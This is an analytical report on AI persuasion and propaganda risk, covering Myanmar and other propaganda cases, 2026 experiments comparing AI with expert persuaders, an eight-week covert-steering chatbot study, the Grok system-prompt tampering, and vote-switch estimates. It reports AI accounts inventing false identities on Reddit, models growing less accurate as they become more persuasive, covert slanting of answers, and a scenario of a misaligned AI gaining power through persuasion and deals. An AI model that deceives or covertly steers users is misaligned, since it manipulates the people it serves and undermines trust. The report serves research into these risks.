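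The timing of the posts doesn't show whether they caused the violence either. According to Amnesty International, Raymond Serrato analyzed 15,000 posts in a group of Ma Ba Tha supporters and found that interactions tripled on August 24 and 25, around the time of the ARSA attacks. The group may have been preparing its members for revenge, but people also talk more when there is shocking news. The army's posts and its attacks continued alongside each other for months, as they would if one caused the other or if the same generals had ordered both.

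The army's conduct suggests the second explanation. In early August, weeks before the ARSA attacks, it was already flying two light infantry divisions into Rakhine State and arming local men. In late 2016, it had used the same tactics in a smaller operation that drove out 87,000 people. Mass expulsions of Rohingya had also taken place in the 1970s and 1990s, before Facebook existed. The army clearly didn't need Facebook to attack the Rohingya, though Facebook may have made the 2017 attack larger or easier.

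Online hatred may have made Rakhine civilians more willing to join the soldiers, as they did in some villages, mostly to loot and burn but also to kill. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar thought that the army had organized these civilians, because they had similar equipment and tasks in different places. Online hatred may also have affected the soldiers. One from the 99th Light Infantry Division posted on August 26 that he couldn't wait to be sent to Rakhine State because of the "Muslim dogs" there. His post is evidence of hatred but not of where he had learned it. Finally, propaganda may have kept the rest of the country from objecting, which could have been its largest effect and would be the hardest to detect.

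The number of killings in Myanmar was perhaps ten times the British threshold for a catastrophe, but there is no defensible estimate of how many Facebook caused. It could be close to zero or in the thousands.

### Which conditions AI could supply

In Germany, Rwanda and Myanmar, the propagandists controlled or dominated a channel that much of the population relied on, and the authorities silenced people who might have challenged the propaganda. Many people in the audience were already hostile to the victims. An organized force then carried out or directed most of the killing. Because all three cases ended in mass killing, they can't show whether a campaign lacking one of these four conditions would have failed. The comparisons within Germany are more informative. They suggest that propaganda is less effective when rivals can still speak, and that it can backfire when hostility is low.

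AI could most easily have supplied the labor. A language model could do much of the work of the hundreds of people who wrote posts in shifts for Myanmar's army. This would have saved the army some money, but it evidently had enough staff already. A small extremist group would gain much more, because it could use a model to do the work of a propaganda department that size. It would still lack military forces comparable to two light infantry divisions.

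Writing better or cheaper posts doesn't give a group control of a channel. Companies that run popular chatbots come closer, since they control what the chatbots tell users. But as long as people could also read newspapers and argue with their friends, even these companies would be more like the Weimar government than the Nazi one. Myanmar's generals didn't own Facebook, and in principle their critics could post there too. The authorities responded by arresting and harassing journalists and activists, and they prosecuted two Reuters reporters who had investigated a massacre of Rohingya. AI could help a government find its critics by reading millions of messages, but the government would still need police to arrest them.

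Prior hostility is the condition that AI might change the most. A radio station broadcasts the same program to everybody, including the people it repels. Suppose a broadcast reaches 50 hostile towns and 50 tolerant ones, causing 20 more denunciations in each hostile town and 10 fewer in each tolerant one. The total rises by 500. If the propagandist could address only the hostile towns, the same broadcast would add 1,000. A chatbot can make this distinction person by person. It could encourage a user who already hates the minority, but talk to his tolerant neighbor about something else or try a milder argument on her.

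It is much less certain that AI could make a tolerant neighbor hostile. AI has shifted people's opinions on policy in experiments, but these do not show that it could get people to denounce someone they know. In Germany and Myanmar, laws, sermons and the media had helped build up hatred over generations. An AI system that talked to people every day for years might have a similar influence, but no experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

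AI can supply an organized force only by persuading people who already belong to one, so the danger it adds depends on what a would-be persecutor lacks. The generals in Myanmar had soldiers, a platform and a public hostile to the Rohingya, so better persuasion would have added little. A government with soldiers and a captive but largely tolerant audience would have more to gain from AI, because its propaganda would otherwise risk backfiring, as Nazi propaganda did among tolerant listeners.

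## The 2026 experiments in which AI out-persuaded human experts

AI could have replaced the hundreds of people who wrote propaganda for Myanmar's army, but that doesn't show it would have been more convincing than skilled humans. The best evidence on that question comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). With funding from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the researchers ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before they collected the data. In 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, AI was more persuasive than every group of humans it was compared with, and lost its lead only when the researchers slowed it down.

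### Debaters and canvassers

The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The effects are points on the 100-point scale, so a 14-point effect does not mean that 14% of people changed sides.

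The 295 human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers. The experts could research the issues in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. Each debater also practiced on about five real participants. The 19 canvassers in the third experiment came from a British fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations in their career. They faced models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue with facts and evidence.

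In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by about 14 points, 6.0 points more than the debaters did. In the third, it moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The researchers found no individual human who was more persuasive than the AI.

The debaters then received a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still lost by 4.1 points.

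### The donation experiment

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

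Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. (The first version of the paper, from June, gave a ratio of nearly three.) The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, which would make the AI about two to ten times as effective. The AI's lead of about 15 pence is more certain.

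Much of that lead came from larger donations. The share of people who donated was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and that share is the nearest equivalent to the share who act in the harm chain.

### Why AI won

The debaters took about a minute and a half to send each message, and their messages averaged 54 words. The AI replied almost instantly, with messages averaging 294 words. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the models to the debaters' speed and message length. Under these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points, almost exactly its lead over the coached debaters, so the two tied. Uncoached debaters had been 6.0 points behind, so they might still have lost narrowly.

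At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders in these two experiments, the number of claims predicted the effect on opinions very closely. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over humans. Participants who talked with the slowed AI also thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Their sense of being understood fell only about half as much as those two ratings.

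This explanation isn't certain, because slowing the AI changed its speed, word count and number of claims at once. The researchers also don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

How much people argue back may also matter. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI argued with every participant, though some believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The topics were as trivial as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. If the result holds for politics, Hackenburg and colleagues may have understated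 AI's advantage by not telling participants what they were talking to.

### More persuasive, less accurate

Much larger experiments had already shown the importance of factual claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports these experiments, which Bengio and colleagues tabulate and which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive.

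The researchers also checked the claims, and rated 81% of them as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of accurate claims fell to 62%, from 78% with other instructions.
- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.
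- They trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most, and always sent that reply. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The evidence is against the idea that lies persuade better. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that has to keep producing claims eventually runs out of solid ones and uses weaker ones.

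In the 2026 experiments, participants were about as likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up whether few or many of the persuader's claims were false. Any check on accuracy would therefore have to come from the companies that build and run the models, or from someone who disputes the claims.

Choosing the best of several replies also weakens the case for relying on large developers to contain the risk. The technique raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone could have built a persuasive chatbot in 2025 without a leading company's permission.

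Most of what these models did was rational persuasion as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, since the models mainly gave reasons and most of their claims were true. The experiments show that AI is a strong persuader in general, but they provide much less evidence about its skill at exploiting fear, loneliness or loyalty.

### What paid conversations leave out

All of these participants had signed up for a study and were paid to take part. The experiments therefore don't test the link in the harm chain where Chen and colleagues lost more than 99% of their audience. The 2026 participants could leave after two exchanges, but most stayed for about six. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would stay that long without pay.

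The sums were also small. Participants in the experiment could give at most £1, which the researchers had just given them. In AppcoUK's real campaign for Save the Children, 22,583 donors gave £824,297 of their own money, or about £36 each. Persuading someone to give away 21 pence more of a windfall is very different from persuading them to join a militia.

The format also suited the AI. Canvassers normally use their voices and faces, but here they had to type to strangers. The researchers blocked copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A real propaganda office would have answers ready to paste. A friend or a priest might also be more persuasive than any stranger.

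Being good at changing opinions may not make an AI good at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the ones that changed attitudes most were no better than the others at changing behavior. In a second study, arguing with information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. For this reason, the donation experiment instead used information about what the gift would do. It also means that a 14-point change in opinion doesn't show how many people will act.

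### How long the effects last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, people who had talked with the AI no longer gave detectably more to charity than those who had talked with canvassers.

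Results from shorter follow-ups follow the same pattern. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, much as in Chen and colleagues' study of immigration. Changes in feelings may fade faster than changes in policy opinions. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat about how Republicans think made Democrats feel warmer towards them, but most of the change was gone within a week.

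A few experiments, however, have found lasting effects. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. People who learn that a theory's main evidence is false may have little reason to believe it again, whereas the news carries new arguments about immigration every day. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgment that lasted at least two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants, which makes it weak evidence.

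The fading of a persuasive effect protects people less when they act soon after the conversation, as they did with the donation, or when the persuader keeps talking, as RTLM did every day. These experiments tested single conversations on a topic, so they can't show whether repetition would sustain or strengthen the effect. An eight-week experiment with a covertly slanted chatbot has since begun to test this.

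### The case for far more persuasive systems

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes (post quoted in Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). AI is already superhuman at persuasion if that means beating experts in a typed argument, and so far the outcomes have not been very strange. People who worry about the prediction usually mean something stronger by "superhuman".

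An AI system only slightly more persuasive than its rivals could gain a great deal of influence if it had that edge in every conversation, negotiation and sale. A casino's edge is also only a few percent on each spin of the wheel, but over a million spins it can hardly lose. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply the models could gain most, even if everyone has equal access, because they decide which positions the models will argue for.

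A slight edge builds up only if the gains last. The follow-up data suggest that changed opinions mostly don't, but money, contacts and favors owed do. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) bases its argument on these lasting gains, and claims that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find a deal that actually benefits them. The paper's example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate learned what every senator wanted and arranged swaps of committee seats that left each of them better off and owing him a favor, though many disliked and distrusted him. An AI could do this among millions of people, using what it gained from each deal to find the next. Everyone might accept their deal while wishing the AI had less power, because one person's refusal would barely slow it down.

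Binder concedes competing AIs might keep one another's share small, though he suspects the smartest would pull ahead. No experiment supports his argument. But he describes a route to power that involves no deception, so a safety test that looked only for manipulation would miss it.

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how an AI whose goals differ from its makers' could persuade people without a sales pitch. Its advice would usually be right, so people would do well to trust it. The danger is that they wouldn't notice the one piece of advice that was slanted, or wouldn't want to look into it.

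### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the best of its day would be only about 3 points more persuasive. Among commercial models, size was not reliably related to persuasiveness. Choosing the most persuasive reply added 2.3 points for open-source models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. The researchers also cite theories of communication that put hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

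Making more claims seems to bring diminishing returns. In the 2026 experiments, going from 12 claims per conversation to 37 added about 4 points. If each further tripling added the same amount, doubling AI's 14-point effect would take roughly 1,500 claims in 15 minutes, more than anyone could read. This rough calculation doesn't apply to an AI that persuades through friendship or well-chosen deals.

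Another obstacle is that a model needs real people to practice persuasion, and the result that matters may take months to appear. In mathematics, it can attempt a million problems and find out at once which answers are correct. Companies with very large numbers of users get more feedback on persuasion than anyone else, so this obstacle is smaller for them than for an extremist group.

The remaining objections are about whether AI's advantage would hold outside the experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations gained a real audience. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the operations OpenAI caught may be less skilled than those it missed.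 But if AI's advantage in the laboratory carried over easily, someone should have found a clear success by now.

### Forethought's estimate

Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought in October 2026, tried to weigh the experiments against this apparent lack of effect. He uses four levels: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans alive, and systems clearly better than any human. His best guess, with moderate uncertainty, is that current AI falls between the first two.

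Linch's rating is compatible with AI's victory over champion debaters because he is rating a much broader ability. His definition of persuasion includes building relationships, holding the public's attention, changing what people take to be common knowledge and inventing religions. He accepts that AI matches or beats professionals at narrow tasks in contrived settings, and that the experiments may not bring out the latest models' full ability. But he sees AI having far less reach and effect in the world than a professional-level persuader should have, and he gives that impression more weight than the few experiments.

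The estimate reasonably describes AI's influence so far, but it is less useful for judging what AI could do, because a lack of visible effects may only mean that few people have seriously tried. A company that sets a safety threshold has to consider what would happen if someone did try.

Linch describes one such attempt. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts reached the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In OpenAI's own test, where paid raters judged written arguments, the same model scored at about the 78th. The AI invented identities to suit the discussion, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor. A malicious campaign could tell the same kind of lies, which an ordinary experiment would forbid. But the forum's users had asked to hear the other side, so the AI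 didn't have to get people to listen, which is the hardest part of persuasion.

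## A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks

The Reddit users in the Zurich study had asked to hear the other side. Most people who open a chatbot haven't, but the company that runs it could slant its answers without telling them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much such slanting would change people's opinions. After eight weeks, it had barely changed them.

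### Three groups

The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their view.

Suppose the policy was a higher minimum wage and a user opposed it. If he asked for a soup recipe, the covert chatbot would give him one. If he asked why his local café had raised its prices, it could slip in an argument that wages had little to do with the increase.

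The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If 100 people whose answers formed a bell curve lined up from the policy's strongest opponent to its strongest supporter, an effect of 0.36 would move someone in the middle past about 14 of the others, and an effect of 0.034 would move them past about one.

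On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 point for the covert chatbot. (The gap looks wider than in standard deviations partly because of rounding, and partly because a yes-or-no question registers only the people who cross from one side to the other.)

The smaller figure is uncertain. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, few enough that chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.034. The true effect might be zero, or two or three times the estimate. Even at three times the estimate, it would be less than a third of the effect of one open conversation.

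The timing probably favored the open conversation, because it came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. But even if that effect had faded as much as effects did over a month in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, about 0.14 would have remained, still four times the covert effect.

### Getting people to talk about politics

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Researchers in these experiments choose the subject and pay people to discuss it, whereas ordinary users choose their own subjects and may go for weeks without mentioning economic policy.

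Chen and colleagues, who include Kalla, expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them. Eight weeks of use didn't make covert arguments effective. But the open conversation in the new experiment moved people by 21 points, compared with 13 in the earlier one on immigration. Familiarity with chatbots may have contributed to the larger effect, though the subject was different and the AI may have been better.

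Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, had made a similar argument in September 2026. He accepts that AI is persuasive in experiments, but considers this the "easy" part compared with getting people's attention and changing views they already hold. He expects these two obstacles to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether it is used for good or bad purposes.

A persuader needs both access to people and their attention to its chosen subject, and the eight-week experiment helps to separate the two. The covert chatbot had access to its users for two months but didn't have their attention for its subject, and it achieved very little.

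Other evidence mostly suggests that persuaders would struggle to get people to discuss politics with an AI. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on *Science* magazine's August 2026 feature "Powers of Persuasion", the feature cites Chen and colleagues' advertising test, in which few people talked with the chatbot. The advertisement produced 102 conversations in which the user wrote something, and 29 of those ended after one message, despite the offer of a dollar. Chen and colleagues add that a political campaign might do worse, because people respond better to universities.

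In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who has run chatbot experiments during elections, calls getting people to engage "a high bar to clear". Tadepalli reports that one campaign in the 2026 US midterms received replies from only 1.7% of the voters its chatbot texted.

People may also resent the attempt. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants imagined that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them through a human or a chatbot. They judged the contact more harshly when its aim was to persuade them, and also when an AI made it. People might react differently to real contact, but this result is consistent with the poor response to the advertisements.

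But Huxiu points out that many people now start these conversations themselves, and its commentator regularly discusses the news with an AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new tax has already given the chatbot their attention.

### What eight weeks could not test

The covert effect of 0.034 depends on both how often the policy came up and how well each argument worked. An effect of this size would result if about one user in eleven had a single covert exchange that worked as well as an open conversation, and the rest had none. It could also result if most users heard several arguments that each did almost nothing.

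If the subject rarely came up, the effect could be much larger in an election or a banking crisis, when millions of people ask about the same thing. If it came up often, slipping arguments into other answers is a poor way to persuade.

The second possibility has some support. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models that answered with their ordinary political lean had no detectable effect on the people who talked with them. The data ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. When the researchers told a model to argue for a side, its effect increased sharply. A covert persuader also has to hold back the many factual claims that gave AI its lead over human experts in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

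Covert steering seems to work better on purchases. Huxiu mentions an experiment from the *Science* feature in which an AI quietly promoted one of two books and 68% of people chose it, 18 percentage points above chance. They had to choose on the spot and probably had little reason to prefer either book, whereas people who already have a view on economic policy have more reason to resist. Slanted advice may therefore be more dangerous when users want help with a decision than when they ask for an opinion.

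The experiment covered one policy, and the covert chatbot always argued against a view the person already had. A chatbot could probably shape opinions on a new question more easily, and a campaign longer than eight weeks might also have a larger effect. If the effect built up at a constant rate, it would reach 0.22 standard deviations in a year, but the effects of persuasion usually fade, so it would more likely level off well below that.

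Like the Gemini studies, the experiment was too small to rule out rare, extreme effects. The chatbot also never tried to steer users onto the subject, though a less patient operator might have it do so.

### A few hours of Grok

In May 2025, someone made Grok, a widely used chatbot, raise a political subject uninvited. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. The edit required Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

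For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white people in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. When a user asked why, Grok replied that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI", SpaceDaily reported. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is often unreliable, but xAI confirmed the next day that an edit was responsible.

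xAI called the edit unauthorized. It said that whoever made the change had got around its review process, and that it had reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out.

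Unlike Myanmar's army, the person who edited Grok's instructions didn't need staff or have to build an audience, because the change immediately applied to everyone who asked Grok a question on X. If xAI's account is right, the person also made the change without the company's permission.

The edit was also clumsy. Anyone on X could see that an answer about baseball had turned into one about South Africa. No one measured whether the replies changed any minds, but they probably convinced few of the people who wanted baseball statistics.

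A more careful edit would have slanted only the answers to questions about South Africa. Each user in a private chat would have seen one answer and had nothing to compare it with. In an online shopping experiment, participants detected an AI's influence less than 10% of the time when the AI had instructions to hide its intent. How quickly people noticed the Grok edit is therefore weak evidence of how long a subtle one would last, and any attempts that went unnoticed are missing from the public record.

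xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, change its review process and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders to spot an edit, provided that the published version is the one in use. It wouldn't reveal a slant that developers had trained into the model itself.

Discovery may also reduce a persuader's influence less than one would hope. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive, so nearly three-quarters of the effect remained. Proof of tampering might reduce the effect more than this general warning did.

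An operator seems to face a trade-off, since gentle steering achieves little and forceful steering attracts attention. It is unknown how effective steering can be without attracting attention. Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that waited for its subject to come up, and Grok's editor made one that raised it abruptly. A chatbot that gradually brought conversations around to its subject might do better than either.

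### What one point is worth

Suppose 150 million people vote, roughly as many as in a US presidential election. If 1% of them switch from one candidate to the other, the first candidate loses 1.5 million votes and the second gains 1.5 million, so the margin moves by 3 million. A candidate who would have lost by 50.5% to 49.5% would instead win by the same margin.

A slanted chatbot with the effect that Velez and colleagues measured would move far fewer votes. Their chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, but an operator who favored one side could convert only people on the other. In an evenly divided country, that halves the number of people converted, to 750,000. If only 40% of voters used the chatbot, the number falls to 300,000. If one in five of those who changed their minds about a policy also changed their vote, 60,000 people would switch, moving the margin by 120,000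 votes, or 0.08 percentage points.

The last two discounts are guesses, and either could be wrong by a large factor. But on these figures the chatbot would change the result of only an extremely close election. It could shift more votes by slanting its answers about the candidates, because the estimate would no longer need a discount for people who change their minds about a policy but not about whom to vote for. People would also notice that slant more easily.

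One point is small, but political campaigns spend heavily on effects of about that size. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, an effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### When rivals cancel out

Advertising rarely decides elections by itself, partly because both sides buy it. If two campaigns have equally persuasive chatbots and reach the same voters, one moves opinion a point to the left and the other moves it a point to the right. Many people may change their minds, but the totals stay the same. For two opposed persuaders of equal skill, the net effect is roughly:

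net shift = effect on each person reached × (share reached by one side − share reached by the other)

If a chatbot with a 1-point effect reaches 60% of voters and a rival with an equal and opposite effect reaches 20%, the net shift is 0.4 points. If each reaches 40%, the shift is zero.

Opposing influences can also cancel out without organized rivals. If 1,000 newspapers of equal size each moved their readers by one point, in a direction decided by a coin toss, their effects would mostly offset one another. The national shift would typically be about 0.03 points, because the average of many independent pushes shrinks with the square root of their number. A single chatbot with the same total readership and the same size of slant would move the whole country by the full point. Among 150 million voters, the newspapers would typically produce a net shift of about 47,000 people, and the chatbot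 would shift 1.5 million.

The chatbot's operator could also choose which side it argued for and when. An influence operation that first has to build an audience gives opponents time to respond, whereas an edit to the chatbot's system prompt could take effect on the last weekend of a campaign.

This effect would face some opposition, because users also read the news and talk to their friends. The participants in the eight-week experiment did too, so its 1-point effect already accounts for ordinary disagreement, but not for a second chatbot arguing the other way. The failure of so many AI campaigns to find an audience isn't reassuring here either, because Tadepalli, who emphasizes that failure, explicitly excludes the case of an AI that controls a platform.

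Huxiu proposes competition as the remedy, with several AI systems in balance and users who don't rely on only one. That would help against a rogue employee or a partisan owner, as long as other companies' chatbots leaned in different directions, but not against a government that could order every company in the country to make the same edit.

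## The 2026 US midterms and Romania's annulled election

Campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements in the US midterms of November 2026, and some used chatbots to text voters. Neither the advertisements nor the chatbots had a visible effect on the results, although experiments had suggested that chatbots persuade voters better than ordinary advertisements do. In 2024, Romania's top court had annulled a presidential election over an online campaign. The court named AI among its reasons, but little of the published evidence concerns AI.

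### Chatbots compared with campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) had chatbots try to persuade voters in the US, Canada and Poland to support a candidate before national elections. In the US experiment, which had 2,306 participants, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of preference. One that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points.

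As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the scale does not measure how many votes changed. An average shift of 4 points could mean that everybody moved slightly towards Harris and no vote changed, or that one person in 25 went from certain support for Trump to certain support for Harris.

These effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements, but Lin and colleagues took the advertisement figures from older experiments on other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the two directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they ran an experiment with 12,988 people on two issues. On immigration, one group watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds in favor of in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants, another chatted with one of four AI models that argued for the same policy, and a placebo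 group watched something unrelated. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

The chatbots argued against raising the minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. They increased opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers adapted a figure from their earlier study.

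Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model on both issues. All four models argued their assigned side in every conversation, so none of the companies' safeguards stopped them. A second experiment in November 2025 tested newer models on 6,157 people, bringing the total to seven models, and Claude was again the most persuasive. Telling a model to rely on information, which had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, made Claude and Grok more persuasive here but OpenAI's models less persuasive.

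The chatbots had more time to persuade people than the video did. A typical conversation in the first experiment included 614 words from the chatbot, which take several minutes to read and answer. Chen and colleagues also asked for opinions immediately afterwards, before the effects could fade. Television advertisements, however, reach people who would never agree to chat with a chatbot.

### What campaigns did with AI in 2026

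By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements, had found 33 ads made or altered with AI. By early September it had found 164, and campaigns had spent just under $80 million on showing them (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*). Spending reached $137 million by October 21 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The final total was at least $187 million, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republicans did about 90% of the spending.

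The true total is probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project finds these advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and AI-looking visuals, but Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure. A script that a chatbot wrote and an actor read would be almost impossible to spot. Spending on the identified advertisements was still less than 2% of the total of about $10.8 billion that AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, had forecast for the cycle.

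In March, Reuters (2026) described a video that the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm had made of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. In it, a computer-altered Talarico read out social media posts that the real one had written years earlier, then added "So true. So true," which he had never said on camera. The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner.

This is a more deceptive kind of attack advertisement, but the viewer can't argue with it or ask it questions. The experiments measured conversation, so the failure of $187 million of AI advertisements would not disprove their results.

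After the election, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reported that AI companies collected data during the midterms that will help them target future ads at very narrow audiences.

Chatbots that text voters are much closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* explains that campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions for engaging people. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, used one. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that somebody was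 listening.

Some people in the texting business expected this to revolutionize campaigning, while others thought that political texts are annoying and that AI wouldn't improve them, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). In the campaign with the 1.7% reply rate that Tadepalli cites, 10–20% of those who replied kept texting for an hour or more, far longer than participants in the experiments did.

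### How many votes a texting campaign could win

If a campaign's chatbot texts a million voters and 1.7% reply, it has 17,000 conversations, of which 1,700 to 3,400 last an hour or more. If 4% of the people who reply switch candidates, the campaign wins 680 votes. The 4% is a generous guess because it treats a shift of about 4 points on Lin and colleagues' scale as if one person in 25 had switched candidates.

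The result is similar in size to Chen, Kalla and colleagues' earlier estimate for chatbot advertisements, which works out to about 440 votes per million people who see one.

Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so 680 switches change it by 1,360. The table applies this rate to some very close American races.

| Race | Winning margin in votes | Switches needed to reverse it | Voters the chatbot would have to text |
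|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa's 2nd congressional district, 2020 | 6 | 4 | about 6,000 |
| California's 13th congressional district, 2024 | 187 | 94 | about 140,000 |
| Presidential election in Florida, 2000 | 537 | 269 | about 400,000 |
| Presidential election in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, 2020 | about 43,000 | about 21,500 | about 32 million |

A texting campaign could have reversed any of the first three results, including the one in Florida that decided the presidency. In 2020, about 11.7 million people voted in the three states. If a chatbot had texted all of them and 1.7% had replied, it would have switched about 8,000 votes at most, too few to change the outcome. A reply rate of 5% would have been enough, if 4% of those who replied still switched.

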